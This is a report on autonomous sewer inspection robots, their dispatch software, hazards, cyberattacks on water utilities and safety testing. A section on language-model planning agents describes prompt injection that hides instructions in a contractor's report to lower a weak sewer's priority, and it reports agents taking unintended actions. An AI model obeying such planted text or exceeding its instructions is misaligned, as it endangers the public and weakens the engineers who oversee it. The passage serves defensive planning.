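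- **Malfunction:** the hardware or software has failed.

When blocked, MAKRO first reversed a few centimetres and tried again. If that failed, it lifted its head in case the obstacle was light waste that the water could wash away. Its third option was to push, which worked in simulation, but Adria and colleagues considered it very risky in a real sewer, where the obstacle could get wedged between two segments. In such cases they would send the robot back to a manhole.

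If a pipe remained blocked, the software removed that pipe from the map and planned a new route that completed as many of the remaining tasks as possible. If the robot could no longer reach its planned exit, it headed for another, such as the next available manhole, where people could lift it out. After a malfunction, it restarted its computer in case the fault was temporary. If it could not move at all, it switched on a transmitter so that people could find it.

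This order of fallbacks is sensible, but most of them need working motors and a clear way out. The evidence is also limited. Adria and colleagues tested the missions in simulation and in an above-ground network of pipes. The tests they describe in Siegburg's sewers covered only entry, recovery and the wireless link.

### What newer robots do instead

Some newer designs make the robot easier to pull out. *A Hermetic, Transparent Soft Growing Vine Robot System for Pipe Inspection* (Heap, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot made from a long, transparent plastic tube that unrolls from its tip as air enters it. Cameras sit inside the tube, and a cable supplies power and sends live pictures to the operator. To remove the robot, the operator lets out the air and pulls it back by hand. The researchers tested it in a real wastewater pipe, but designed it for pipes without junctions.

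In one test, Xbot-2, a wheeled robot for sewers about 7.5 centimetres wide, got stuck at a raised edge in a pipe joint and its motors stalled. A wire holds the robot's wheels against the pipe wall, and slackening the wire lets the robot shrink. Umemura, Taniguchi and Kakogawa (2026), in *Development of a 3 in Sewer Pipe Inspection Robot*, later got the robot past the edge by slackening the wire.

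The software detects the edge from the current in the wheel motors. The motors drew 1.2 to 2 amps in normal driving and almost 3 when the robot stalled. When the current passes 2.5 amps, the robot slackens the wire, reverses for half a second and drives forward again. This worked with one joint in a test pipe. The researchers chose the threshold for that experiment and still have to test whether the robot can get out in an emergency.

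SPPIRO, an untethered robot from the University of Michigan, crawls like an earthworm through pipes 14 to 20 centimetres wide. According to the university's *An earthworm-inspired robot to inspect complex pipelines*, it moves at 6.5 millimetres per second in horizontal pipes. At that speed, retreating 50 metres would take more than two hours, so the robot would need a very early warning of trouble.

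PIPEON has returned to the planning problem and, according to CORDIS, is developing risk-aware mission planning to make robot failures less likely. In two PIPEON workshops, whose results were published in 2026, the utilities' first concern was having to extract a broken robot. Their first requirement was to know the robot's location, whereas the researchers wanted richer data. Few people took part, so the results may not represent utilities in general.

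### Robots that got stuck

Inspection equipment can get stuck even when an operator is watching. In Simi Valley, California, a remote-controlled camera fell through a hole in an eight-inch sewer while a contractor was inspecting a blockage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crews Dig Up Pipe to Retrieve Camera*. The city paid $784 to hire the camera and $3,000 to dig up and repair the pipe. It would have had to dig there anyway to fix the hole, so the stuck camera may have added little to the bill.

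A county's inspection crawler got stuck in a storm drain in Littleton, Colorado. The county called a company, GPRS, to find it, and GPRS warned that digging it out could be expensive and could damage the camera. GPRS has an interest in saying so because it sells the alternative to digging, but the warning is reasonable.

Waiting can also make recovery impossible. After a mine collapse in Utah, rescuers lowered a robot through a borehole and left it there overnight. By morning the hole had shifted and the robot could not return to the surface, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*. The ground around a sewer is usually far more stable, but a robot waiting in a collapsing pipe could be trapped the same way.

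These cases show how recovery can go wrong but not how often. To apply the dispatch rule, a utility needs to know the chance that a robot will get stuck, which it can estimate only if it records every trip, including the uneventful ones. The estimate would apply only to one type of robot in one type of pipe.

A robot can also break down without meeting an obstacle. *Development of a Practical Articulated Wheeled In-pipe Robot* (2024) describes a robot for rising mains that had passed smoothly through test pipes. In an experiment, its resin case softened and broke, and its camera could not record the inside of the sewer clearly. Success in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a robot will withstand sewage.

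### Losing track of where it is

A robot can measure distance by counting the turns of its wheels, but wheels slip on grease. Motion sensors help, although their errors build up as the robot travels. Long stretches of pipe look alike, so a camera may not reveal that the robot has misjudged its position.

If a robot's distance measurement were off by 2 percent, a crack 100 metres into the pipe would be recorded 2 metres from its true position. A crew could dig in the wrong place, or fail to find a robot that had stopped. Pipebots proposed using manholes and hydrants as fixed points to correct the robot's estimated position, and combining maps from several robots.

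A separate locating signal is useful because it doesn't depend on the robot's own estimate of its position. Sensors above ground track SmartBall, a free-floating device that detects leaks by sound, as it moves through the pipe, according to the City of Walled Lake in Michigan. Operators catch it in a net downstream. This works well on a planned route, but a dispatch system that could choose any pipe would need sensors in many more places.

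### Running out of power

SmartBall's battery lasts 21 hours, partly because the water moves it along. MAKRO had to drive itself and ran for about two hours. The Pipebot Patrol robot at Seaham also worked for only hours at a time.

A robot that has to return to its starting point can't always use half its battery on the way out. Suppose that driving back against the flow takes twice as much energy per metre as driving out with it. A robot that turns back with half its battery left will stop halfway back. To return with 20 percent in reserve, it has to turn around after using about 27 percent.

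The software should therefore recalculate the turning point during the trip, using the actual power consumption. Pipebots also suggested charging stations at manholes and hydrants. These would shorten the distance a robot has to cover on one charge, but a faulty station could strand a robot whose route depended on it.

### A sudden rise in flow

Rain can fill a pipe that held only a shallow stream, and a pumping station can start without warning. The force on a robot rises roughly with the square of the water's speed, so water moving four times as fast pushes about sixteen times as hard.

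Municipal Sewer & Water's *Municipality finds answer to complex pipe inspection in challenging environment* (2024) describes a crawler that lost control in a strong current and repeatedly hit the pipe walls, even though a winch was holding it back. The contractor stopped because the current could have swept the crawler into a river, and then fastened a camera to the hose of a vacuum truck. An operator held the hose as the camera moved down the pipe.

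Rising mains are harder still. A 2023 feasibility study, Pipebots for Rising Mains, reported flow of up to 2.4 metres per second and pressure surges that could exceed 10 bar. The team tested its crawler in clean water, in a test rig that did not reproduce those conditions.

A utility could keep robots out when heavy rain is forecast and keep nearby pumps off while a robot is in the pipe. But pumps can't stay off for long without risking a flood. Because rain also sets off alarms, a dispatch system might send the most robots when the pipes are most dangerous for them. The dispatch rule therefore has to assume a higher chance of losing a robot as the flow rises.

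### Damage to a weak pipe

An inspection can damage the pipe. *Small Main Condition Assessment* (2020), a presentation on inspecting water mains, lists triggering a pipe break and losing the tool as risks. A robot can strike a weak section, and crews may have to drill into a live main to insert the robot.

Robots that grip the walls also have to balance traction against the pressure they put on the pipe. With three driving units, Xbot-2 could pull with 103 newtons, about twice as much as its single-unit predecessor. More grip helps a robot climb over a joint or drag a cable, but pressing harder could break a corroded wall.

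Designers can limit the robot's force on the pipe wall and spread it over a larger area, or use a floating or soft robot. A utility could also exclude pipes listed as fragile in its records, but those are often the pipes that most need inspection, and the records may be wrong. The robot should therefore be gentle even in pipes that the software classifies as sound.

### Sparks in sewer gas

Decomposing sewage can produce methane, and spilled petrol can release vapour into a sewer. Either can explode if it mixes with enough air and meets a spark or a hot surface. A robot's motors, battery and electronics could ignite the mixture.

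Designers can limit the electrical energy in a circuit so that even a fault can't ignite the gas, or enclose the parts in a case that contains an explosion. Either method takes up space or restricts power. Pipebots called explosion protection a substantial challenge for small robots. MAKRO's prototype was waterproof but not explosion-proof, and its planned successor was to be both.

European Union law regulates both the place and the equipment. Directive 1999/92/EC requires employers to classify areas where explosive gas may occur:

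| Zone | Explosive gas mixture | Equipment category normally required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present continuously, for long periods or frequently | 1 |
| 1 | Likely to occur occasionally in normal operation | 2 |
| 2 | Unlikely in normal operation, and brief if it occurs | 3 |

Directive 2014/34/EU, known as ATEX, defines the equipment categories. Category 1 equipment must stay safe even after two independent faults, or have a second means of protection if the first fails. Category 2 equipment must stay safe after the faults designers normally expect. Great Britain has similar rules.

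A robot moves between zones, so it has to meet the requirements of the most dangerous zone it could reach, including any pipe it might enter by mistake. For every route, the dispatch system needs the zone of each pipe the robot could reach. If the records don't show a pipe's zone, the software should not treat the pipe as safe.

Gas also makes it harder to choose a safe state. Switching off a robot that isn't explosion-proof removes some sources of ignition but leaves it blocking the sewer. Driving it out keeps its motors running in the gas. A robot certified for the zone can keep moving, so the utility has to choose the safe state before it sends a robot in.

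### Keeping drinking water clean

A robot in a water main can introduce bacteria, leak lubricant or battery chemicals, or stir up sediment. Customers could drink the contaminated water before anyone noticed. Using separate robots for sewers and water mains removes one source of contamination, but a robot that has only worked in clean water still needs disinfecting.

A robot can be hard to disinfect. The Pipebots for Rising Mains team planned to flush its launch chamber with chlorinated water before and after each trip, mainly to protect workers from sewage. In its risk assessment, the team warned that flushing might leave debris on the robot and that chlorine might not fully sterilise it. The team suggested cleaning the robot by hand and investigating other ways to sterilise it. A robot with smooth surfaces and few crevices would be easier to clean.

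The robot's materials matter too. In England, Regulation 31 of the Water Supply (Water Quality) Regulations 2016 generally restricts water companies to approved substances and products when they introduce anything into the public supply. The EU's Drinking Water Directive of 2020 sets hygiene requirements for materials that touch drinking water, but was written mainly for permanent parts such as pipes and fittings. A robot that stays in a main could touch the water for months, so a utility would have little reason to hold it to a lower standard than the pipe.

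## Could someone deceive the system or take it over?

Yes, attackers have already taken control of pumps and locked utilities out of their own equipment. Physical harm has been limited so far, partly because workers could go to the pumps and run them by hand.

An attacker can choose what fails and when. Two sensors rarely fail together by accident, but an attacker with access to both could disable them on the night of a storm. A utility therefore can't estimate the risk of an attack from its records of past breakdowns.

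### Readings, software and commands

False readings can mislead a dispatch system even when it is working correctly. In the single-alarm example, a sewer that raises no alarm has only a 0.05 percent chance of being blocked. Sending a robot there would cost £800, for an expected benefit of about £8. If someone suppressed the alarm from a blocked sewer, the software would follow its rule and leave the robot in the depot. False alarms could draw robots away from the sewers that need them.

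Someone could also tamper with the decision software. In the same example, an intruder who halved the estimated loss from a flood would keep the robots in the depot after an alarm, even if every sensor was accurate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, also warns of data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from.

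An attacker who can send commands directly to the equipment doesn't need to mislead the software. Small computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate pumps, valves and alarms. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* compares them to a household thermostat, which reads the temperature and controls the heating. An attacker who controls one of these computers can therefore access both the readings and the commands.

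A false command to a robot would usually only waste a trip, whereas one to a sewage pump can cause an overflow, but a robot that stopped in a narrow sewer could block it. Radio has a short range underground, so an attacker at the surface, like the utility, would struggle to steer a robot deep inside a pipe. The utility would therefore mainly have to protect the instructions that the robot receives before it goes in.

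### The sewage releases at Maroochy

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, Australia, began stopping when they should have been running. Some alarms never reached the central computer, which also lost contact with several pumping stations. The council had recently installed a radio system to control its 142 stations. It was easier at first to blame installation errors, according to Abrams and Weiss in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. The German magazine Computerwoche reported that staff also suspected a neighbouring control system or poor software.

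The cause was Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that had installed the system. He had resigned in December 1999, and the council had then turned him down for a job. He drove around the district with stolen radio equipment and sent false commands to the pumping stations.

After nearly two months without an explanation, engineers confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The system had kept no log of its messages, so a Hunter Watertech employee named Yager started recording them. Many of the false messages appeared to come from pumping station 14. Yager visited the station and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He gave it a new number, so that any later message from "station 14" had to be false.

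The attack continued after it was identified. The council sent workers to run the pumps by hand, but they could not keep up, and on 26 March about 800,000 litres of sewage overflowed. It polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss quote an environmental official who described dead marine life, black water and an unbearable stench. The spill was only about 2 percent of the sewage the network handled in a day, so even a brief loss of control can do serious local damage.

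Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment inside. The faults did not return to their normal level until October. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and Hunter Watertech more than A$500,000, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The court found Boden guilty on 30 counts and sentenced him to two years in prison. An appeal court set aside six of the convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place, according to Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions.

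### The attacks of July 2026

Boden attacked one network from a car, whereas attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Utilities in at least seven states reported similar incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached internet-connected controllers and cut operators off from them. CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted that month, according to TechRadar.

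The attacks did some physical harm. Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into drinking-water pipes. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. Utility officials said the water had remained safe to drink, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The city used water stored in a tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, the attack disrupted communications with several sewage pumping stations, and the city continued operating manually.

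The FBI found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. It also depended on what the controller did, since losing a controller that only monitors a tank is less serious than losing one that runs a pump. The federal government had not named the attackers by mid-August, although two groups linked to Iran had claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*.

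The federal government warned separately that month that Iranian-affiliated attackers had broken into controllers across several US industries, including water. According to Mondaq's summary, attackers in related activity falsified the data on operators' screens and disabled alarms and automatic shut-offs, so unsafe conditions could develop without the operators knowing. A human on the loop who relied on such a screen would have had no reason to intervene.

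These attacks have not yet caused a disaster, but the utilities they hit still had staff who could work the pumps. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had historically been localised and had done minimal damage to poorly protected industrial sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He also warned that the consequences could be devastating for vulnerable systems.

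### When nobody is there to notice

Suppose an attacker fakes 100 alarms on a dry night to send out all 100 of a utility's robots. A person has to approve each trip, and each order has an independent 10 percent chance of looking odd enough for that person to stop and investigate. On average, about nine robots would leave before the person noticed. Without human approval, all 100 would leave, in less than two minutes if the software made one decision a second.

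Even an inattentive person approving commands can limit an attack that requires many of them. The protection is much weaker if every command looks equally plausible, because someone who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. On a rainy night, for example, 100 alarms might not seem strange. Approval also does little against an attack that suppresses alarms, because the software then proposes no trips for the person to approve.

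A person who notices something odd may still misunderstand it. At Maroochy, people saw the faults for weeks and took them for the usual early problems of a new system. A record of the messages and a visit to the station helped correct that mistake. A utility that removed the approval step could keep both safeguards by logging every command and sending someone to check a few sites each week, including sites with no alarms.

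Software could also pause dispatch whenever more than 20 robots are due to leave within an hour, so the fake alarms would send out 20 robots instead of 100. But this limit could delay help during a real storm, much as the attempt to avoid false alarms at Taum Sauk disabled a safeguard. A utility could let a duty manager lift the limit, but then someone who stole the manager's password could lift it too. People who approve decisions could also misuse that authority themselves, and Boden's use of inside knowledge shows how much damage a trusted person can do.

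CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that attackers were using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, to attack more organisations and do it faster. The agents exploit the same weaknesses as before, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. This makes ordinary precautions, such as taking controllers off the open internet, more urgent. CISA cautioned that even well-run utilities may have connections through modems that staff or suppliers installed without recording them.

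### What governments ask of utilities

In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

It advises utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Whether this applies to a dispatch system is debatable. An order to start a pump is clearly active control, but an order to inspect a pipe is closer to a maintenance recommendation until the robot starts clearing or repairing the pipe.

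Utilities should also be able to switch any process that uses AI back to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance says they should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. It warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

Skilled staff may not be enough if there are too few of them, as Maroochy found. If one crew could look after five pumping stations, running all 142 by hand would take 29 crews at once. A utility that cut its staff because software now made the decisions would have too few people to fall back on manual operation. The FBI therefore recommends practising manual operation, which would also show a utility how many people it needs.

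The guidance is strictest about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. It is less restrictive about other machine learning, such as models that predict when equipment will need maintenance, but it advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults, as in the single-alarm example.

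Another recommendation is that control networks should push data out to the AI without giving it a permanent way back in. A dispatch system could then read the sewer levels and send robots, but an intruder who took it over could not use it to reach the pumps. The one-way link would not protect the software from false readings. It would also prevent the software from keeping a nearby pump off while a robot was in the pipe, so a person or a separate local controller would have to do that.

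Later guidance has added to these principles. In autumn 2026 the US National Security Agency recommended "zero trust" for operational technology, which means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network and checking every user, device and message. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the advice is mainly for defence and national security systems. Small water utilities may find it hard to follow, since many have few staff and depend on remote connections to monitor distant pumps and tanks.

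### Language-model agents in the planning office

Software companies now market language-model agents to water utilities. One agent announced in June 2026 takes requests in ordinary language, draws up plans for replacing pipes, changes the planning criteria and compares scenarios. Its advertised functions do not include operating pumps or dispatching robots. This fits the pattern CISA describes, in which language models usually run on a utility's business network and may work with data exported from the control network.

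Such an agent can still affect the condition of the sewers, because if it gives a weak sewer a low priority, the utility may not inspect that sewer for years. Someone could try to cause this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a contractor's report. An engineer reviewing the plan might catch an absurd ranking but would be less likely to notice that one pipe had moved a few places down a list of thousands.

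An agent can also exceed its instructions without any attacker. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Giving an agent no means of dispatching robots is therefore stronger protection than a written instruction not to dispatch them.

Governments have begun to give similar advice. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on AI agents, warning that an agent could gain more access than intended. They recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026). They also prioritize being able to reverse an agent's actions over efficiency, in a passage quoted by the website TinyFish.

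By that standard, an agent could draft an inspection plan, because staff can correct a draft before anyone acts on it. Letting it cancel inspections would be riskier, because nobody can reverse a flood that an inspection would have prevented. US agencies now expect some agents to go wrong despite such limits, and in October 2026 they published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A utility's preparation would include knowing how to cut off an agent's access and find every work order it had changed.

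## How can the system be tested before it is put to work?

A utility can find many of a dispatch system's faults before the system controls any robots. Engineers usually organise this work around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument matters as much as the tests, because a robot's perfect performance in a clean pipe is little evidence of how it will perform in a greasy one.

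Six British regulators and safety bodies discussed such arguments at a workshop on autonomous inspection robots in September 2024. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, report that participants wanted the safety case to start early in the design and to cover failures as well as normal operation. They also wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's job. The workshop's examples came from railways, a nuclear site, piers and firefighting drones, but the same steps also suit sewer robots.

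### Stating the use and its limits

Suppose a utility wants software to send inspection robots into one town's gravity sewers. The utility would first set limits, such as sending robots only into pipes 15 to 60 centimetres wide and only in dry weather.

The utility also has to write down its assumptions. One robot discussed at the workshop photographs a room containing radioactive material. Its mission assumes an accurate map of the inspection points, a charging station outside the room and stable radiation levels while the robot is inside. If the radiation rises, evidence from tests at the old level may no longer apply. The flow in a sewer can change within minutes, so a dispatch system would need to detect rain, stop sending robots and pass the waiting jobs to people.

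### From hazards to requirements

Next, the utility would list what could go wrong and turn each hazard into a requirement that somebody can measure. These are invented examples:

| Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A sewer blocks and no robot or crew goes | The system detects at least 95 percent of blockages within 24 hours | Crews block sewers deliberately |
| A robot enters explosive gas | The system never sends a robot to a pipe with no recorded gas zone | Engineers delete zones from a copy of the records |
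| A robot stops and blocks the pipe | A crew can remove it before any property floods | Crews time the removal of a disabled robot |
| A storm sets off thousands of alarms | The system ranks all the jobs within a minute | Engineers replay a storm with ten times as many alarms |

People have to choose what share of blockages the system must detect. If a town has 40 blockages a year and its utility is prepared to miss two, the system has to detect the other 38, or 95 percent.

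Some requirements can be seen to fail without a test. In the earlier example, a blocked 22.5-centimetre sewer filled in about half an hour, but the crew took an hour to arrive. The utility would have to exclude such pipes or keep a crew nearby.

Engineers can then test each part, including the sensors. Dark Fibre 2, a British project, uses fibre-optic networks to detect leaks. To test the system, its team released water at known places and rates, then checked whether the system could detect the leaks and distinguish them from traffic noise, according to the Ofwat Innovation Fund's *July 2025* (2025), a set of project updates. Because the team created the leaks, it knew where they were and how fast they flowed. Utilities seldom have such information when they test a sensor on faults that arise naturally. The update gives no detection rate.

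A system can perform poorly even if each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose the sensors detect 98 percent of blockages, the software correctly interprets 98 percent of those readings, and help arrives in time for 98 percent of the resulting jobs. The system deals with only about 94 percent of blockages. Engineers therefore have to test the complete system too, including what happens when a single power cut disables several parts.

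### What the safety standards leave out

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a float switch that stops a pump. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, limits how often such equipment may fail dangerously and sets out how engineers should specify, build and test it. The standard works well for a switch that might stick or a program that might depart from its specification.

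A neural network can run without fault and still mistake a fracture for a crack. Nobody can fully specify what a fracture looks like in every image, so the network learns from examples. IEC 61508 has no method for judging whether those examples were good enough, or whether a learned policy makes sensible choices. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults, except at the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO 21448 does address functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, though it is a standard for road vehicles.

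The University of York has published two guides that help fill this gap. AMLAS (2021) covers a single machine-learning component. Developers first establish what the component has to do to keep the whole system safe, then turn this into requirements for the model and its data. They have to justify how they trained the model, test it on data they kept separate, and show that it still works after they install it in the larger system. At each stage they record the evidence and the argument that links it to the safety requirement.

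This would expose some problems early. For example, if a utility needed software to recognise sewage leaking out through the pipe wall, the developers would have to show that their images covered such leaks. They could not do so with WRc's library alone, because it has fewer than ten examples.

York's other guide, SACE (2022), covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. Developers who follow it define the conditions the system will operate in, identify hazardous situations there, and plan for what happens when the system leaves those conditions. For a sewer robot, the plan would cover rain that starts after the robot has gone in.

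Engineers can also keep the learned software away from the most critical safety functions. The workshop's nuclear robot has a separate safety program that monitors its behaviour and intervenes if the robot breaks a rule. Participants wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system were independent. A utility could likewise use a small conventional program to refuse any trip into a pipe with no recorded gas zone, whatever the AI recommended. This works better against dangerous trips than against missed ones, because the program has nothing to refuse when the AI doesn't order a trip.

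### One claim and its weakest point

A safety case contains many claims, and each needs its own evidence. One claim might be that, in dry weather, the system detects at least 95 percent of blockages in the town's sewers within 24 hours.

Crews could test how reliably the system detects blockages by using inflatable plugs to block sewers at 59 randomly chosen places, with pumps standing by to prevent floods. If the system's true detection rate were 95 percent or lower, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of detecting all 59.

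The main weakness of this evidence is that a plug blocks a sewer at once, whereas fat builds up over weeks. Software that keeps updating its estimate of the normal level can miss a slow rise, and another 59 tests with plugs would not show whether it does. The utility could limit its claim to sudden blockages, or it could feed the software a series of readings that rise by a millimetre a day. That would test the software's response to a slow rise, but not whether a real sensor covered in grease would measure the rise correctly.

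### Replaying past records

Most utilities have years of sensor readings, work orders and flood reports. Engineers can feed the old readings into new software in their original order and record what it would have done. This test is cheap, and it covers real storms and sensor failures that a designer might not think of.

Replay can show whether the software crashes when a reading is missing, how many robots it would have requested on the worst night, and whether it would have raised an alarm before a known flood. At Taum Sauk, for example, engineers could have run a new rule on the recorded levels to check whether it detected that the display stayed flat while the pumps were running.

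When engineers test the software by replaying past years, they have to withhold any data recorded after the moment being replayed. If the software was trained on those same years, it may simply have memorised the floods. Work orders can also reveal a blockage if staff added notes after a crew had found it.

A more basic problem is that engineers can't score a new policy just by looking up what happened, because the software would sometimes have made a different decision. If a crew visited a sewer and no flood followed, the records don't show whether it would have flooded without the visit.

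### Reweighting past decisions

Suppose, with invented figures, that dispatchers handled 200 serious alarms and 800 mild ones. They sent a crew to 90 percent of the serious alarms and 10 percent of the mild ones, with these results:

| Alarm | Crew sent? | Alarms | Floods | Weight | Reweighted floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Yes | 180 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |
| Serious | No | 20 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
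| Mild | Yes | 80 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Mild | No | 720 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |

Dispatchers sent crews mainly to serious alarms. For that reason alone, floods followed 15 percent of the alarms that received a crew and 6 percent of the others, which makes crews appear to increase the risk of flooding.

Reweighting corrects for this by dividing each record by the chance that the dispatchers would have made that decision. They sent crews to one in ten mild alarms, so each of those records counts ten times, standing in for nine similar alarms where no crew went. The engineers can then estimate the result of a new policy by adding up the rows that match it:

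| Policy | Floods per 1,000 alarms | Crew visits |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a crew | 160 | 0 |
| What the dispatchers did | 86 | 260 |
| Send to serious alarms only | 80 | 200 |
| Always send a crew | 60 | 1,000 |

Sending crews only to serious alarms would have prevented slightly more floods than the dispatchers did, with 60 fewer visits. Sending a crew to every alarm would have prevented the most floods, but the utility might not have had enough crews for 1,000 visits. The method treats each alarm separately, so it does not account for crews being busy elsewhere.

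The estimates can also depend on very few events. Only two floods followed visits to mild alarms, and one more would have raised the estimate for always sending a crew from 60 floods to 70.

Reweighting fails completely if the dispatchers never took the action in question. If they had sent no crews to mild alarms, there would be no records to give extra weight. For the same reason, a utility that has only ever sent crews can't learn from its records how often a robot would get stuck.

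The estimate can also be wrong if dispatchers had reasons for their decisions that they didn't record. If they ignored the 20 serious alarms because residents had told them by phone that the water was already going down, those sewers were less likely to flood than the other 180, and the estimate of 160 floods without any crews would be too low. If they instead held crews back because the roads were under water, the estimate might be too high. Utilities can reduce this problem by asking dispatchers to record their reasons.

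Long-term policies are even harder to evaluate, because the whole sequence of decisions has to match past practice. If a new policy has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with past practice each month, only about one pipe in 4,096 will have a matching record for a whole year.

### Severn Trent's simulated sewers

A simulation can estimate what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. Severn Trent, a utility in the English Midlands, used this approach for an AI system designed to control sewage pumps. When it launched the project, Severn Trent (2023) said the technology at sites such as pumping stations would operate independently, using forecasts and live monitoring. The Ofwat Innovation Fund awarded the project £1,998,000. Its 12 partners included other water companies, Microsoft, BT, the University of Exeter and the National Cyber Security Centre.

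BT says the test area was a six-mile section of the network at Alfreton. Three linked models simulated the network and produced coordinated pumping schedules for before, during and after a storm. Pumping needs to be coordinated because emptying one part of a network before rain can make room for stormwater, but pumping too quickly can overload the sewers downstream.

In simulation, the schedules reduced spills by more than 20 percent. The fund reported this in its learning report on wastewater projects, and Ofwat Innovation Fund's *January 2025* (2025) and the July update repeated it. None of these documents gives the number of storms, the volume of sewage or the range of results, so readers can't tell whether the benefit came from many ordinary storms or a few unusual ones.

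According to the Ofwat Innovation Fund, a lack of high-quality raw data also made it harder to train the AI and affected the project's overall results. The team had checked its model against real data before the planned deployment, which is some reassurance. But if the model misjudged, for example, how much sewage the pipes could store, schedules that worked in simulation could cause spills at Alfreton.

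The team also designed middleware, a layer of software between the AI and the pumps that manages the AI's instructions so that the equipment carries them out safely and correctly. The fund does not list the middleware's checks, but it could, for example, reject an order to run a pump when the wet well is almost empty, since running dry can damage a pump. Such a check is easier to test than the AI because engineers can write down exactly which orders it should reject. It might not detect a harmful schedule in which each individual order looks reasonable.

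By the time of the fund's learning report, the team had a complete design for the middleware and was preparing to build it. Other partners were also preparing for live use. By July 2025 South West Water had upgraded its pumping station equipment and expected to be ready for a trial that summer. Thames Water had tested whether its existing communications equipment could carry out the AI's instructions.

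The partners planned to publish a blueprint for other utilities to follow. According to the Ofwat Innovation Fund's *Artificial Intelligence of Things Enabling Autonomous Waste Catchments*, the blueprint was being finalised in July 2025 and the project was due to finish that October. Neither the final blueprint nor any live results appear to be public.

Severn Trent's contract notice *Trial of AquaAdvanced Urban Drainage* (2025) describes a £764,400 contract with SUEZ for a 12-month trial of a commercial alternative, starting in August 2025. Severn Trent wanted software that could recommend changes and also update the control settings automatically. The notice does not mention Alfreton, so it is unclear whether this system replaces the earlier one, and no results appear to be public either.

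Severn Trent's plans for sewage treatment works are more cautious. Under its *Waste Digital Twin* (2026), staff would at first carry out the software's recommendations by hand, and the company would move towards full automation later.

### Why a drop in spills may prove little

Even live results could be misleading. Severn Trent's spills per storm overflow fell by 41 percent in 2025, according to LBC's *Severn Trent Water breached rules for failing to deal with sewage dumps*. The regulator partly credited better processes and £98m of investment, and LBC's report does not mention AI.

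The Environment Agency's *Fewer and shorter storm overflow spills in 2025, new monitoring data shows* reports that the average number of spills per overflow in England fell from 31.8 in 2024 to 20.5 in 2025, largely because 2025 was unusually dry after a wet year.

Suppose AI had reduced spills at an average overflow in 2025 by 20 percent, from 20.5 to 16.4. A comparison with the previous year would have shown a 48 percent reduction, because spills also fell for other reasons. A utility could get a fairer result by tossing a coin before each storm to decide whether the AI or the ordinary controls would run the pumps.

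### Checking every path a policy can take

Running a simulation many times may still miss a rare sequence of events. If a policy has a 3.5 percent chance of causing a failure in each run, 1,000 runs could easily produce between 24 and 46 failures. A sequence with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not appear in those runs.

Probabilistic model checking instead calculates the chance of failure from every path that the model allows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sound sewer has a 10 percent chance of becoming worn each year and a worn sewer has a 5 percent chance of collapsing. A policy of doing nothing allows three ways for a sound sewer to collapse within three years:

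| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes worn | Collapses | – | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00500 |
| Becomes worn | Stays worn | Collapses | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.00475 |
| Stays sound | Becomes worn | Collapses | 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00450 |

The total is 1.425 percent. No other path leads to a collapse in this model, so the answer is exact.

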